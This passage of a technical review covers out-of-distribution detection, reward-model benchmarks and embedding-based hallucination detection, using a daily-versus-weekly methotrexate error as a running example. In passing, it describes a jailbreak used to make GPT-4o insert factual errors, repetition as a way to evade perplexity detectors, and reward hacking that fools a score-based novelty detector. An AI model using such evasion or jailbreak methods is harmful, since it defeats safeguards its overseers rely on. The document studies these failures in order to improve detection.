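| RTE | SNLI | 0.451 | 0.812 | +6.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.765 | 0.680 | −8.3 |

Perplexity separated film reviews from Yelp reviews almost perfectly, although the classifier was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews. An AUROC of 0.987 guarantees that some threshold flags at least 87% of the Yelp reviews and only 10% of the film reviews. A service that used that threshold would send people thousands of reviews that the classifier already handled well. The shift from SNLI to MNLI produced nearly the same AUROC, but the classifier's accuracy fell by 12 points, so the detector's score did not indicate which shift was harmless.

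Arora and colleagues, however, argue for flagging both in safety-critical uses such as healthcare, since a developer may not know in advance whether accuracy will hold up, and a wrong prediction does more harm than an unnecessary review. They also suggest that where classifiers generalize well, developers might do better to adapt them to the new domain than to detect it.

The derivation describes an ideal classifier, and real ones differ from it. When the team used a classifier about three times larger, its confidence separated film reviews from Yelp reviews much better. They speculate that the larger model kept some background features in its representation.

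Distance between embeddings shows the same trade-off, depending on whether the model has been fine-tuned. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, measured Mahalanobis distance before and after fine-tuning a language model on a classification task. After fine-tuning, the average AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.723 for background shifts and rose from 0.742 to 0.885 for semantic shifts.

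The team traced the change to lost information. SST-2 film reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB film reviews average 230, so length alone nearly separates the two datasets. As training on SST-2 continued, the embeddings retained less information about sentence length and word order, and the detector became worse at picking out IMDB reviews. Putting the two distances on a common scale and averaging them gave more even results, but such an average also flags harmless background shifts.

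Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found an even sharper contrast. With newsgroup posts as the familiar data, Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from a model not trained for the task separated six of seven other datasets with an AUROC of 1.000. On unseen categories within a single news dataset, the AUROC was only 0.550. Training the model on the familiar categories raised this to 0.877. Without that training, using distance to the nearest familiar examples instead of Mahalanobis distance raised it to 0.816.

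### Small edits and repeated phrases

The hardest cases in the 2021 study resemble the change from "weekly" to "daily". They are IMDB reviews that earlier researchers had paid people to edit, reversing the verdict while changing as few words as possible. Detecting the edited reviews by confidence gave an AUROC of 0.637, and by perplexity 0.535. Even a simple detector trained on edited reviews, using only the words they contained, reached 0.775.

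The experiment shows that a small edit disturbs these detectors little, but it does not show that they should have flagged the edited reviews. A positive review that an editor has turned negative still has one of the two labels the classifier knows, so no warning is needed if the classifier labels it correctly and confidently. An answer edited to recommend daily instead of weekly methotrexate for arthritis is different, because raters' approval of the weekly version gives no support to the daily one.

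On some other test sets, perplexity did much worse than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.045 on a set of paired sentences that differed by an antonym, so the language model almost always gave the novel cases higher probability than the familiar ones. Adding "and true is true" five times to a familiar example produced an AUROC of 0.196. Language models give high probability to repeated phrases, and the antonym pairs repeated most of their words. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to evade such a detector.

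### Distinctions a classifier never learned

Confidence can also fail to detect semantic shifts, although the derivation suggests it should catch them. An unseen class lowers confidence only if the classifier's features distinguish it from the familiar classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the position paper mentioned earlier, uses images to show how this failure can happen.

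In one experiment, a small network was trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested on pictures of dogs. Mahalanobis distance in the network's features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur and four legs are enough to distinguish a cat from a truck, so training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Its features for the two animals largely overlapped, and no distance measure can detect differences that are missing from the features.

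In other cases the features contain the difference, but irrelevant features obscure it. Li and colleagues tested four models trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object. For each set of novel images, they found the directions in which the features of the familiar and novel images varied most, and kept whichever number of them between 32 and 256 gave the best detection. Measuring Mahalanobis distance in only those directions raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average.

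A detector in actual use could not obtain this gain this way, because the directions were selected using the novel images. The useful directions also differed between kinds of novelty. In one model, the 32 directions that helped most with unseen kinds of object made the detector worse at detecting pictures of textures and photographs of wildlife. These results illustrate the learnability theorems' conclusion that familiar data alone may not be enough to determine what a detector should look for.

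The argument is more likely than the numbers to carry over to reward models. Preference training reinforces features that predict raters' choices. If the interval between doses never affected those choices, training did not teach the model to distinguish "weekly" from "daily". But the dog experiment used a small network and three classes, whereas a reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text. It probably represents dosing intervals already, and the more likely difficulty is that the relevant difference contributes little to the total distance.

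### When length predicts the label

The definition of a background feature also causes a problem with preference data. The "label" of a pair of answers is the rater's choice, so a background feature would have to be unrelated to that choice. But raters in open preference datasets chose the longer answer 56–63% of the time, according to figures that *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) takes from an earlier study. Length is therefore a semantic feature by the formal definition. A longer answer may be better because it is more complete, but padding a wrong answer does not make it right. Preference data only record what affected ratings, so someone still has to decide which features should count.

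*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on that judgement. It counts correctness and safety as substance, and length and formatting as style. Its 1,327 prompts cover general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, and each has a good answer and a bad one.

For each general question, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct answer. The team then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors. People checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained the errors. For mathematics and code, the team sampled many answers from GPT-4o and picked one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety questions pair a refusal with a harmful answer or, if the question is harmless but sounds alarming, a helpful answer with a needless refusal.

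GPT-4o also rewrote every answer in other styles, so each has a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each style of good answer with each style of bad answer gives nine comparisons. The Normal score covers the three in which the styles match, the Easy score covers the three in which the good answer has the more elaborate style, and the Hard score covers the three in which the bad answer does. A reward model that guessed would score 50% on each.

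One question concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a 50.2% chance that a rater would prefer the correct sentence. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, which implies a 54% chance that a rater would prefer it to the correct one.

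The reward model with the best overall score in 2024 got 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard scores for mathematics and code were 28.4% and 30.7%, so it usually rated the wrong answer higher when that answer had the more elaborate style. Some models with lower overall scores did better on Hard. One reached 69.4% on Hard but only 57.5% on Easy, which suggests that it simply rated plainer answers higher.

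A few reward models try to separate substance from style by giving one score for correctness and another for verbosity. Liu and colleagues tested one with 340 billion parameters. Its correctness score distinguished good answers from bad ones on safety questions, where refusing and complying look very different. On mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so a score labeled "correctness" does not always measure correctness.

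### Scores since 2024

Hard scores have since risen a lot, at least for the best models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models together selected from a pool of 40 million. The table compares three of these models with the 2024 leader and with two versions of a different team's model, one trained before and one after an attempt to remove its style bias.

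| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with 14 million discarded pairs reversed and added where people or models disagreed with the original choice | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
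| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The Normal column matters as much as the Hard one because it shows how well a model tells right from wrong when the answers' styles match. The best Skywork models improved on both, so they became better at spotting errors as well as less responsive to style. The Gemma model improved only on Hard. Wang and colleagues estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change its performance on the Easy and Hard comparisons, then retrained it with weights chosen to improve Hard at Easy's expense. Hard rose by 14.2 points, while Easy fell by 14.0 and Normal by 1.5. The model had lost much of its preference for elaborate answers but was no better at spotting errors.

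*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing debiasing methods also consistently lowered Easy scores while raising Hard ones. A gain on Hard alone is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has become more sensitive to substance.

Models in common use still vary widely. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that five reward models averaged 52.5% on Hard. Editing only the final layer, to reduce its dependence on attributes such as length and confident tone, raised the average to 60.8%. They also built a test from public votes between chatbot answers, selecting pairs in which style conflicted with the voters' choice. Four of the five unedited models agreed with the voters less than 40% of the time. One of these, a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model, scored 60% on Hard but 22.9% on this test. Voters can be wrong, so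 their votes are a poorer guide to correctness than RM-Bench's checked errors. Even so, the gap between the two scores is a reason not to treat a Hard score as a general measure of resistance to style.

Another approach has a language model reason about how two answers differ before judging them. The system in Chen, Huang and colleagues' *RightDiff* (2026) lists the differences and marks each as material or immaterial. It then writes criteria based on the material ones and applies them to both answers. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The distinction between material and immaterial differences is close to the one between semantic and surface differences, but the system draws it anew for each pair. The system's best version averaged 76.1% over all of RM-Bench. The paper presents this as better than every open-source reward model, but its comparison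 omits Skywork-Reward-V2, whose best model had averaged 96.0% the year before.

### Style biases outside RM-Bench

RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, and a reward model can be free of biases related to those features but still have others. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the Llama-based Skywork model that scores 86.5% on RM-Bench Hard.

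They first tested length, using school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model showed the familiar bias toward padded answers. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. RM-Bench's Hard comparisons would not expose this new bias, because their correct answers are the shorter or plainer ones.

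Expressions of doubt had a larger effect. When the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A reward model with this bias might prefer a confident "once a day" to a hesitant "once a week". All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt, although a patient would want the opposite.

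The reward models also sometimes favoured a wrong answer because the user had suggested it. The team selected questions that each model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and the Skywork model that did so well on RM-Bench favoured it 31% of the time. The models had enough information to rank these answers correctly, but the added suggestion changed their rankings.

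Fein and colleagues tested for a subtler bias by measuring whether rewards rose or fell when an answer's phrasing was especially typical of one language model compared with nine others. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A reward model may therefore favour an answer partly because its phrasing resembles that of a language model whose answers raters liked.

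The team tried to remove the biases involving length, doubt and deference by finding a direction for each in the reward model's embeddings and deleting it. The length direction runs from the average embedding of concise correct answers to the average embedding of padded ones. Subtracting each answer's component along it reduced the length bias, and the same method worked for doubt. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than a point. The method failed for deference to users because much the same direction also encoded whether a user was right. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' image models, directions useful for one purpose interfered with another.

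### Rewording that should not change the ranking

Long, well-formatted answers are familiar and popular, so RM-Bench tests the effect of an attractive style more than that of an unfamiliar one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests unfamiliar wording more directly. It applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, an older benchmark of good and bad answers. These transformations should not change which answer is better, and most alter both answers in the same way so that any loss of quality affects them equally.

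Some transformations are mechanical, such as surrounding the text with quotation marks or putting a space on each side of every punctuation mark. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors, or use a language model to paraphrase the text. A few are deliberately misleading. One adds the comment "bad" to each line of correct code and "good" to each line of incorrect code, which does not affect what the code does.

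All ten reward models became less accurate, and some fell below 50% on the harsher transformations. Accuracy also dropped substantially under natural transformations. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that ranked first on the original benchmark did not rank first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

In the original benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct answer put its final result in a box, while every wrong answer put it under a heading that read "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original score had come from recognising the box. A detector could get a high AUROC in the same way if the unsupported answers in its test set had a distinctive format.

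The team also trained a reward model to score paraphrases more consistently. To the usual penalty for giving an answer the wrong score, they added 10 times the squared difference between the answer's score and its paraphrase's score. If an answer scored 2.0 and its paraphrase 1.4, the extra penalty would be 10 × 0.6², or 3.6. A model could avoid the extra penalty by giving every answer the same score, but the usual penalty discourages that.

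On a set of difficult chat questions, the transformations lowered accuracy by 16.6 points with ordinary training and by 8.7 points with the new method. Compared with ordinary training, the new method reduced accuracy on the original questions from 70.6% to 66.4% but raised it on the transformed ones from 54.1% to 57.7%. It also helped with transformations unlike any in training, although on safety questions the ordinary model was more accurate even after the transformations. Where the method works, surface novelty reduces accuracy less, so there is less reason to flag it.

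The team acknowledges that the transformations do not always preserve meaning. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original for versions produced by translating a text into Spanish and back, converting it to speech and back, or deleting a random word. In Frias's measurements, replacing "withhold" with "administer" left a similarity of 0.96. The embedding models differ, but a threshold of 0.7 would probably let many reversed instructions through. Deleting a "not" could make the supposedly better answer the worse one, and the benchmark would then count a correct ranking as an error.

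### Wrong scores and unnoticed novelty

These benchmarks mostly measure whether a reward model ranks answers correctly. A model can do that without being able to detect answers outside the range that raters have judged, and vice versa.

RM-Bench records a failure when a reward model prefers a long answer with an injected error to a short correct one. The result is the same whether raters had never judged a similar claim or had judged several and preferred the wrong ones. Telling these cases apart would require searching the training data for comparable answers.

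A correct ranking is equally ambiguous and does not establish that the answers are supported. The Skywork models based on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size and were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs, yet they scored 70.1% and 86.5% on Hard. The difference most likely came from knowledge already in the underlying language models.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model that judged English summaries of English texts. To create a distribution shift, the researchers machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The model's accuracy was 72.3% on the original pairs, 70.3% when only the source texts were translated, and 65.7% when only the summaries were translated. Translation should preserve which summary is better, apart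 from the translator's mistakes, so the drop in accuracy comes mainly from surface novelty.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words so they could increase the shift gradually. With light editing of the summaries, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so the model was overconfident. With heavy editing, confidence fell as well and roughly matched accuracy again. They caution that the original preferences may no longer apply to heavily scrambled text, and that random edits do not represent any real shift.

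Their detector used only the two reward scores in a pair:

novelty = −log(e^(first score) + e^(second score))

Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a novelty of −2.2, and scores of 6 and 5 give −6.3, so higher rewards make a pair count as more familiar. The detector identified translated summaries with an AUROC of 0.728 and translated source texts with an AUROC of 0.631. It has a weakness as a safeguard against reward hacking, because training against a reward model produces answers with unusually high scores, which the detector treats as the most familiar. The level of the scores is also partly arbitrary, because Bradley-Terry training depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

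Even a perfect detector of translation would have been little help in finding wrong rankings. At the measured accuracies, the reward model would wrongly rank 277 of 1,000 original pairs and 343 of 1,000 pairs with translated summaries. The detector would flag all 1,000 translated pairs, which include 55% of the wrong rankings and 48% of the correct ones, so its AUROC for detecting wrong rankings would be only 0.54.

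## Tests of embedding distance on false answers that resemble true ones

Translating a summary changes nearly every word but keeps its claims, whereas the dangerous methotrexate instruction makes a different claim because of one changed word. Most tests of small wording changes that alter a claim come from work on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements that language models make up. Embedding distance is an attractive way to look for hallucinations because it takes little compute and needs no access to the model that wrote the answer.

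### Distance from a source document

Many chatbots retrieve documents and then answer from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. An answer that strays far from its documents may be unreliable. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested three scores that rise as an answer strays from its documents. To see how the scores work, suppose the document is a leaflet that tells arthritis patients to take methotrexate once a week, and the chatbot answers "once a day".

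Sinha averaged three scores. The first is one minus the cosine similarity between the answer and the closest document. It would be low here because the leaflet and the answer concern the same drug and the same patients. The second uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The model rates each sentence of the answer, and the least supported sentence determines the score, so this score should catch the error. The third is the share of the answer's content words with no counterpart in the documents. Any word with a similarity of at least 0.3 counts as a counterpart, and "day" and "week" are probably similar enough.

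To choose a threshold, Sinha used conformal prediction, a method that turns any score into a rule with a known error rate. The method sorts the scores of answers already known to be false and places the threshold near the bottom. With 600 false answers and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 31st lowest score. A new false answer from the same source then has about a 95% chance of reaching the threshold and being flagged. The guarantee doesn't limit how many acceptable answers are flagged, so even random scores would satisfy it by flagging about 95% of all answers.

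| Dataset | Origin of the false answers | False answers flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped in from another question | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Written by six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50.0% |

The swapped answers were easy to detect. They came from questions on the same general topic, but an answer to a different question usually mentions different people and things. Faithful answers scored 0.11 on average and swapped ones 0.49, with almost no variation around either figure.

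On HaluEval, the average embedding distance was 0.302 for faithful answers and 0.332 for false ones, and the scores varied much more. Lowering the detection target helped little. When the rule flagged 81% of false answers, it still flagged 90% of faithful ones, which is worse than flagging 81% of answers at random. The answers closest to their source documents were disproportionately false, since 19% of false answers but only 10% of faithful ones scored below the threshold.

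A larger embedding model from OpenAI also flagged every faithful answer, as did a method based on a language model's attention to the document. A reranker, which reads the document and the answer together but learns only to judge relevance, flagged 99% of them. The best of the calibrated alternatives, a pair of models trained to judge whether one text follows from another, caught 93% of false answers but flagged 57% of faithful ones. Reading both texts together is apparently not enough if a model has learned to judge relevance rather than support.

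Sinha also gave the documents and answers to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked whether each answer was faithful. It flagged 67% of the false answers and only 7% of the faithful ones. Sinha estimates that the embedding method would flag roughly 78% of faithful answers if it were set to catch the same share of false ones. GPT-4o-mini is clearly better, but the popular comparison of 7% with 100% exaggerates its lead, because the 100% is the embedding method's false positive rate when it catches 95% of false answers. GPT-4o-mini gave one-word replies, so it had no threshold that could be adjusted to reach 95%. The test covered only 200 answers, and an appendix gives GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate as 11%.

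The WikiBio result also warrants caution, because about 92% of its 238 texts contain errors, which leaves at most about 19 faithful ones from which to estimate a false positive rate. False texts had higher average scores than faithful ones on both datasets, 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. These averages don't support Sinha's argument that false texts score higher than faithful ones on WikiBio but lower on HaluEval.

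These false positive rates do not apply directly to a reward model, because they come from comparing answers with a source document, and a reward model's answers should be compared with answers that people have rated. A correct answer can be far from the source document and close to the rated answers, or the reverse. It is still difficult, however, to tell two texts apart by embedding distance when they differ in a single claim.

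### How the false answers were written

ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers in *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) on request, though Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. The researchers gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a relevant passage, and told it to write an answer that sounded plausible but was wrong. They asked for wrong answers at most about five words longer than the right ones. They generated two for each question by different methods and had ChatGPT select the more plausible one. For a question about a man's political party, the right answer was "Conservative" and the wrong one "Labour Party".

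The benchmark also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people checked for errors, finding hallucinations in 977. Sinha instead used false answers from the part written on request, each paired with a correct answer.

HaluEval therefore selects errors that resemble right answers. It is a good test of whether a detector can find semantic novelty when there is little surface novelty, but a poor guide to how often a chatbot's own mistakes resemble right answers. This selection also weakens Sinha's suggestion that RLHF makes errors harder to detect by making models more fluent. GPT-3 made its mistakes without being asked to, while ChatGPT was told to make its mistakes plausible, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

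RAGTruth is better evidence about ordinary mistakes, because its answers come from models doing the task. In this test, embedding distance flagged 94.5% of false answers but also 87.7% of faithful ones, which is only slightly better than flagging answers at random. The test included only 65 faithful answers, so the true rate of flagging them could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 95%.

A much larger set of spontaneous errors gave a similar result. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured whether language models recognise particular people, such as computer scientists, by comparing the models' answers with reference descriptions. The average cosine similarity to the reference was 0.88 for 84,518 answers that showed recognition and 0.80 for 43,831 that did not, but the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold separated them. A made-up biography of a computer scientist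 can still describe the right subfield, which is enough to put its embedding near the reference.

### Sentences that differ by a negation

Negation is a useful test because it can reverse a claim while changing very little else. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original sentence, and the ninth placed both at the same distance. For one of the eight, the original's similarity was 0.82 to the paraphrase and 0.94 to the negation.

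Cao then ran the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated one sentence of each pair, and Cao used eight embedding models to measure whether the original was closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair. When people had rated the paired sentence as roughly similar, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases. Even when the paired sentence was nearly equivalent in meaning, the negation was closer in about 23% of cases.

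The embeddings may reflect their training objective. On the rating scale used for these sentence pairs, two sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in important information score 0.6 out of 1, so two opposite instructions about the same drug count as fairly similar.

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) traces the problem to contrastive training, which moves the embeddings of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both natural responses to a question about Australia's capital, so training gives them similar positions relative to the question. Marín predicts that angles between embeddings cannot separate such answers, but acknowledges that nobody has proved this for contrastively trained models in general.

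Further training can change the distances. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) started with an embedding model that scored the similarity of "Global warming is real" to "Global warming is a hoax" at 0.81, and to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" at only 0.78. They continued training the model on about 248,000 sets of three sentences, each containing an original, a hedged version to move closer to it and a negated version to move away from it. Afterward, the similarity to the hoax sentence fell to 0.39, and the similarity to the sentence that agrees rose to 0.85.

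The change that produced this improvement also lowered the model's score on a group of document retrieval tests from 43.1 to 35.8, although its average over 56 general tests fell by less than two points. A search engine should find pages that dispute a claim as well as pages that support it, so an embedding suited to fact-checking may work less well for search.

### One large change among 300 small ones

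The arithmetic of distance explains how an embedding can register a change that a detector then misses. Suppose an embedding has 300 directions, and harmless differences between acceptable answers vary independently along each one, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. The squared distance of an acceptable answer from the centre then averages

300 × 0.03² = 0.27

This figure varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.03² × √600, or about 0.022.

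If changing "weekly" to "daily" moves an answer by 0.1 along one direction, it adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared distance on average. This is less than half of the ordinary variation. But along that direction the answer has moved 0.1/0.03, or 3.3 standard deviations, which harmless variation would rarely produce.

Rewriting the answer in verse might instead move it by 0.05 along each of 100 directions. Each move is only 1.7 standard deviations, which is unremarkable by itself, but together they add 0.25 to the squared distance. That is more than 11 times the ordinary variation, so the detector flags the verse almost every time.

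Mahalanobis distance does not solve the problem here, because the spread is the same in every direction. It divides every distance by 0.03, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In the earlier example, it picked out a small change of a rare kind because the spread differed between the two directions.

Unequal spreads do not make detection much easier either, because Mahalanobis distance puts every direction on the same scale but still adds them all up. Whatever the individual spreads are, the squared distance of an acceptable answer averages 300, with a standard deviation of about 24.5. A change of 3.3 standard deviations in one direction adds only 11 to the squared distance. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector would catch the change half the time only if it were about 6.4 standard deviations.

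The table compares this detector with two others, all at a false positive rate of 5%. It assumes that the dosing interval has its own direction among the 300.

| What the detector measures | Wrong doses caught |
|---|---|
| Distance over all 300 directions, ordinary or Mahalanobis | 12% |
| The largest deviation along any one of the 300 directions | 37% |
| Deviation along the direction for dosing interval | 95% |

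The AUROC is 0.62 for distance over all the directions and 0.99 for the dosing direction alone. In the middle row, the relevant direction is not known in advance, so all 300 must be checked. About 23% of acceptable answers deviate by 3.3 standard deviations or more in at least one direction, so the threshold has to rise to about 3.8.

The calculation simplifies real embeddings, whose directions are correlated, so a factual change rarely affects only one. It also assumes that the embedding represents the dosing interval at all.

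### Successful detectors and what they used

Some studies have detected false answers from embedding geometry. Marín did so fairly well on HaluEval itself, by dividing the angle between the answer and the question by the angle between the answer and the source passage. This ratio is above 1 when the answer is closer to the passage than to the question. On 10,000 questions, it averaged 1.18 for correct answers and 0.91 for false ones, and the AUROC averaged 0.805 across five embedding models.

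This result conflicts with Sinha's less than it appears to. If the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.805 would correspond to a false positive rate of about 67% when the detector catches 95% of false answers. That rate is much better than Sinha's 100%, but few services could use a detector with so many false positives. Unlike Sinha's scores, Marín's ratio also takes the question into account.

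The way ChatGPT wrote the false answers may explain part of Marín's success. Marín warns that text written under an instruction to be false can carry traces of that instruction. In HaluEval, five extra words can make a one-word answer six times as long, and if those words repeat the question, they will move the answer's embedding closer to the question's. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple statistics of answer length rivalled or beat much more complex detectors on three other question sets.

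To avoid such traces, Marín had a person answer 212 questions from memory without knowing the answers, and matched the lengths of the right and wrong answers to within 20%. Some of the wrong answers borrow vocabulary from a neighbouring subject. One explained gene editing by describing protein folding, and Marín expects this to produce a detectable shift in embedding distance. Another invented a 15% withdrawal tax on an American retirement account but used only ordinary financial terms, and Marín expects distance to miss errors like that. These expectations fit the division between surface and semantic novelty, since only the gene-editing error also changes the vocabulary.

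Kersting, Castelli and colleagues found a signal using a score that does not use labels for individual answers (*Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, 2026). They embedded every sentence of the US federal regulations and recorded how the embedding changes from one sentence to the next. For a new pair of sentences, the score measures how much this change differs from the changes at similar points in the regulations. It averages only the 50 largest of the 1,024 coordinate differences, which reduces the dilution described above.

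To test their method, Kersting and colleagues had a language model answer questions about the 2016 regulations without seeing them. A larger model then compared 979 of the answers with the text. The average score rose from 1.23 for supported answers to 1.58 for contradicted ones. Averages alone do not show how well the score sorts individual answers, and the researchers recommend an "unsure" category for middle scores. They chose settings such as the number 50 using labelled examples, so the method is not wholly independent of labels.

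An earlier positive result probably reflects differences between two language models rather than between true and false answers. Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 the same 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Llama 2's training data ended before these events and Llama 3's did not, so the researchers labelled every Llama 2 answer false and every Llama 3 answer true. A detector based on embedding distances then classified new answers with 66% accuracy.

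The detector may have learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. The two labels correspond exactly to the two models, and the team assumed that answers from the same model would lie closer together. The 66% was also the best result from many combinations of settings, on a test of about 256 answers. Other reported combinations scored between 47% and 63%. The best combination reduced each answer to a single keyword before embedding it, and a single keyword can hardly express a claim or show whether it is true.

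### Labels and repeated samples

The most impressive figures come from *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, by Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026). The researchers asked ten language models 200 questions, such as who won the men's singles at the Australian Open in 2020. Each model answered each question 150 times. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labelled the answers true or false, and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The researchers dropped cases with fewer than five true answers or fewer than five false ones, which left about 231,000 answers.

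They first computed the ratio of distances between true and false answers to distances within each group. It was only 1.13, so the groups were badly mixed. They then used the labels to find the direction that best separates the groups, using Fisher discriminant analysis. This method takes the difference between the two groups' averages and gives less weight to directions in which answers vary a lot within a group. Along that direction, the ratio rose to 7.26.

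That increase is limited evidence because each direction was fitted to at most 150 answers in an embedding with 384 dimensions. When there are fewer points than dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random. Results on answers not used to fit the direction are better evidence. On those answers, accuracy averaged 87.2% and F1, which combines the share of false answers that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, averaged 90.7%.

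Because 80.9% of the answers were false, a rule that called every answer false would have an accuracy of about 81% and an F1 of about 89%, so the fitted detector's F1 above 90% is barely an improvement. For one Mistral model, the rule's accuracy would have been 87.6%, slightly higher than the detector's 86.8%. For Phi-4, only 66% of the answers were false, so the detector's accuracy of 85.2% was a real gain.

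Most of this gain came from using labels to choose the directions. Accuracy was lower when the team chose them without labels, even though the final step still compared each answer with labelled ones. One such method, whitened principal component analysis, keeps the directions with the most variation and rescales them to equal spread, as Mahalanobis distance does. Its accuracy was about 74% with two or three directions and fell to 58% with 15, as one would expect if the extra directions mostly added noise.

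The fitted direction may not represent truth in general, since Ricco and colleagues fitted a separate one for each question and each model. Correct answers about the 2020 Australian Open all name Novak Djokovic, so the direction might only track whether his name appears. The team found that performance levelled off after about 30 to 60 labelled answers per question. Anyone who has labelled that many answers already knows who won and could search the rest for the name. The team left open whether a direction fitted to one question works for another.

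Sampling several answers to the same question can help detect false ones without labeled data. Semantic entropy, one such method, measures how widely the answers vary in meaning. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it detected false answers with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.83, using ten samples per question. The method works when a model's errors vary between samples, but it would miss an error repeated in every sample, such as a recommendation to take methotrexate daily.

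### Absent or outweighed

As with the image classifiers, an embedding may not encode the difference between a false answer and a true one, or other differences may outweigh it. A developer can fix the second problem by measuring distance differently, but the first requires a different representation.

Reweighting an embedding's coordinates, without retraining the model, is one way to tell true paraphrases from false ones. Cao tested this on sets of three candidate sentences, only one of which preserved the original's meaning. The candidates combined negations with opposites, so counting the word "not" did not help. The method gave more weight to coordinates that tended to place a true paraphrase closer to the original than a false one. With 200 training examples, it raised average accuracy across eight embedding models from 59% to 74%, compared with 33% for guessing.

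Reweighting cannot add information, so the embeddings must already have contained information that the ordinary similarity measure underused. But the choice of examples mattered, as weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy on this harder test by only about two points.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found the same thing in the image-and-caption model CLIP. A search for "no dog" should favour images without dogs, but across many kinds of object, such searches ranked an image without the object above one with it only 11% of the time. The named object dominated the score, even though the text embeddings contained information about negation. The difference between the embeddings for "not X" and "X" was fairly consistent, and using that difference alone gave an AUROC of 0.70.

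Amplifying a weak signal does not help when the signal is wrong. For searches of the form "neither A nor B", the part of the embedding specific to the negation pointed the wrong way and ranked images correctly only 17% of the time. For a single negation, detecting the object first and then reversing the result in ordinary code was more reliable, ranking images correctly 89% of the time. The hospital rule suggested earlier, based on drug, disease and dosing frequency, is a medical equivalent.

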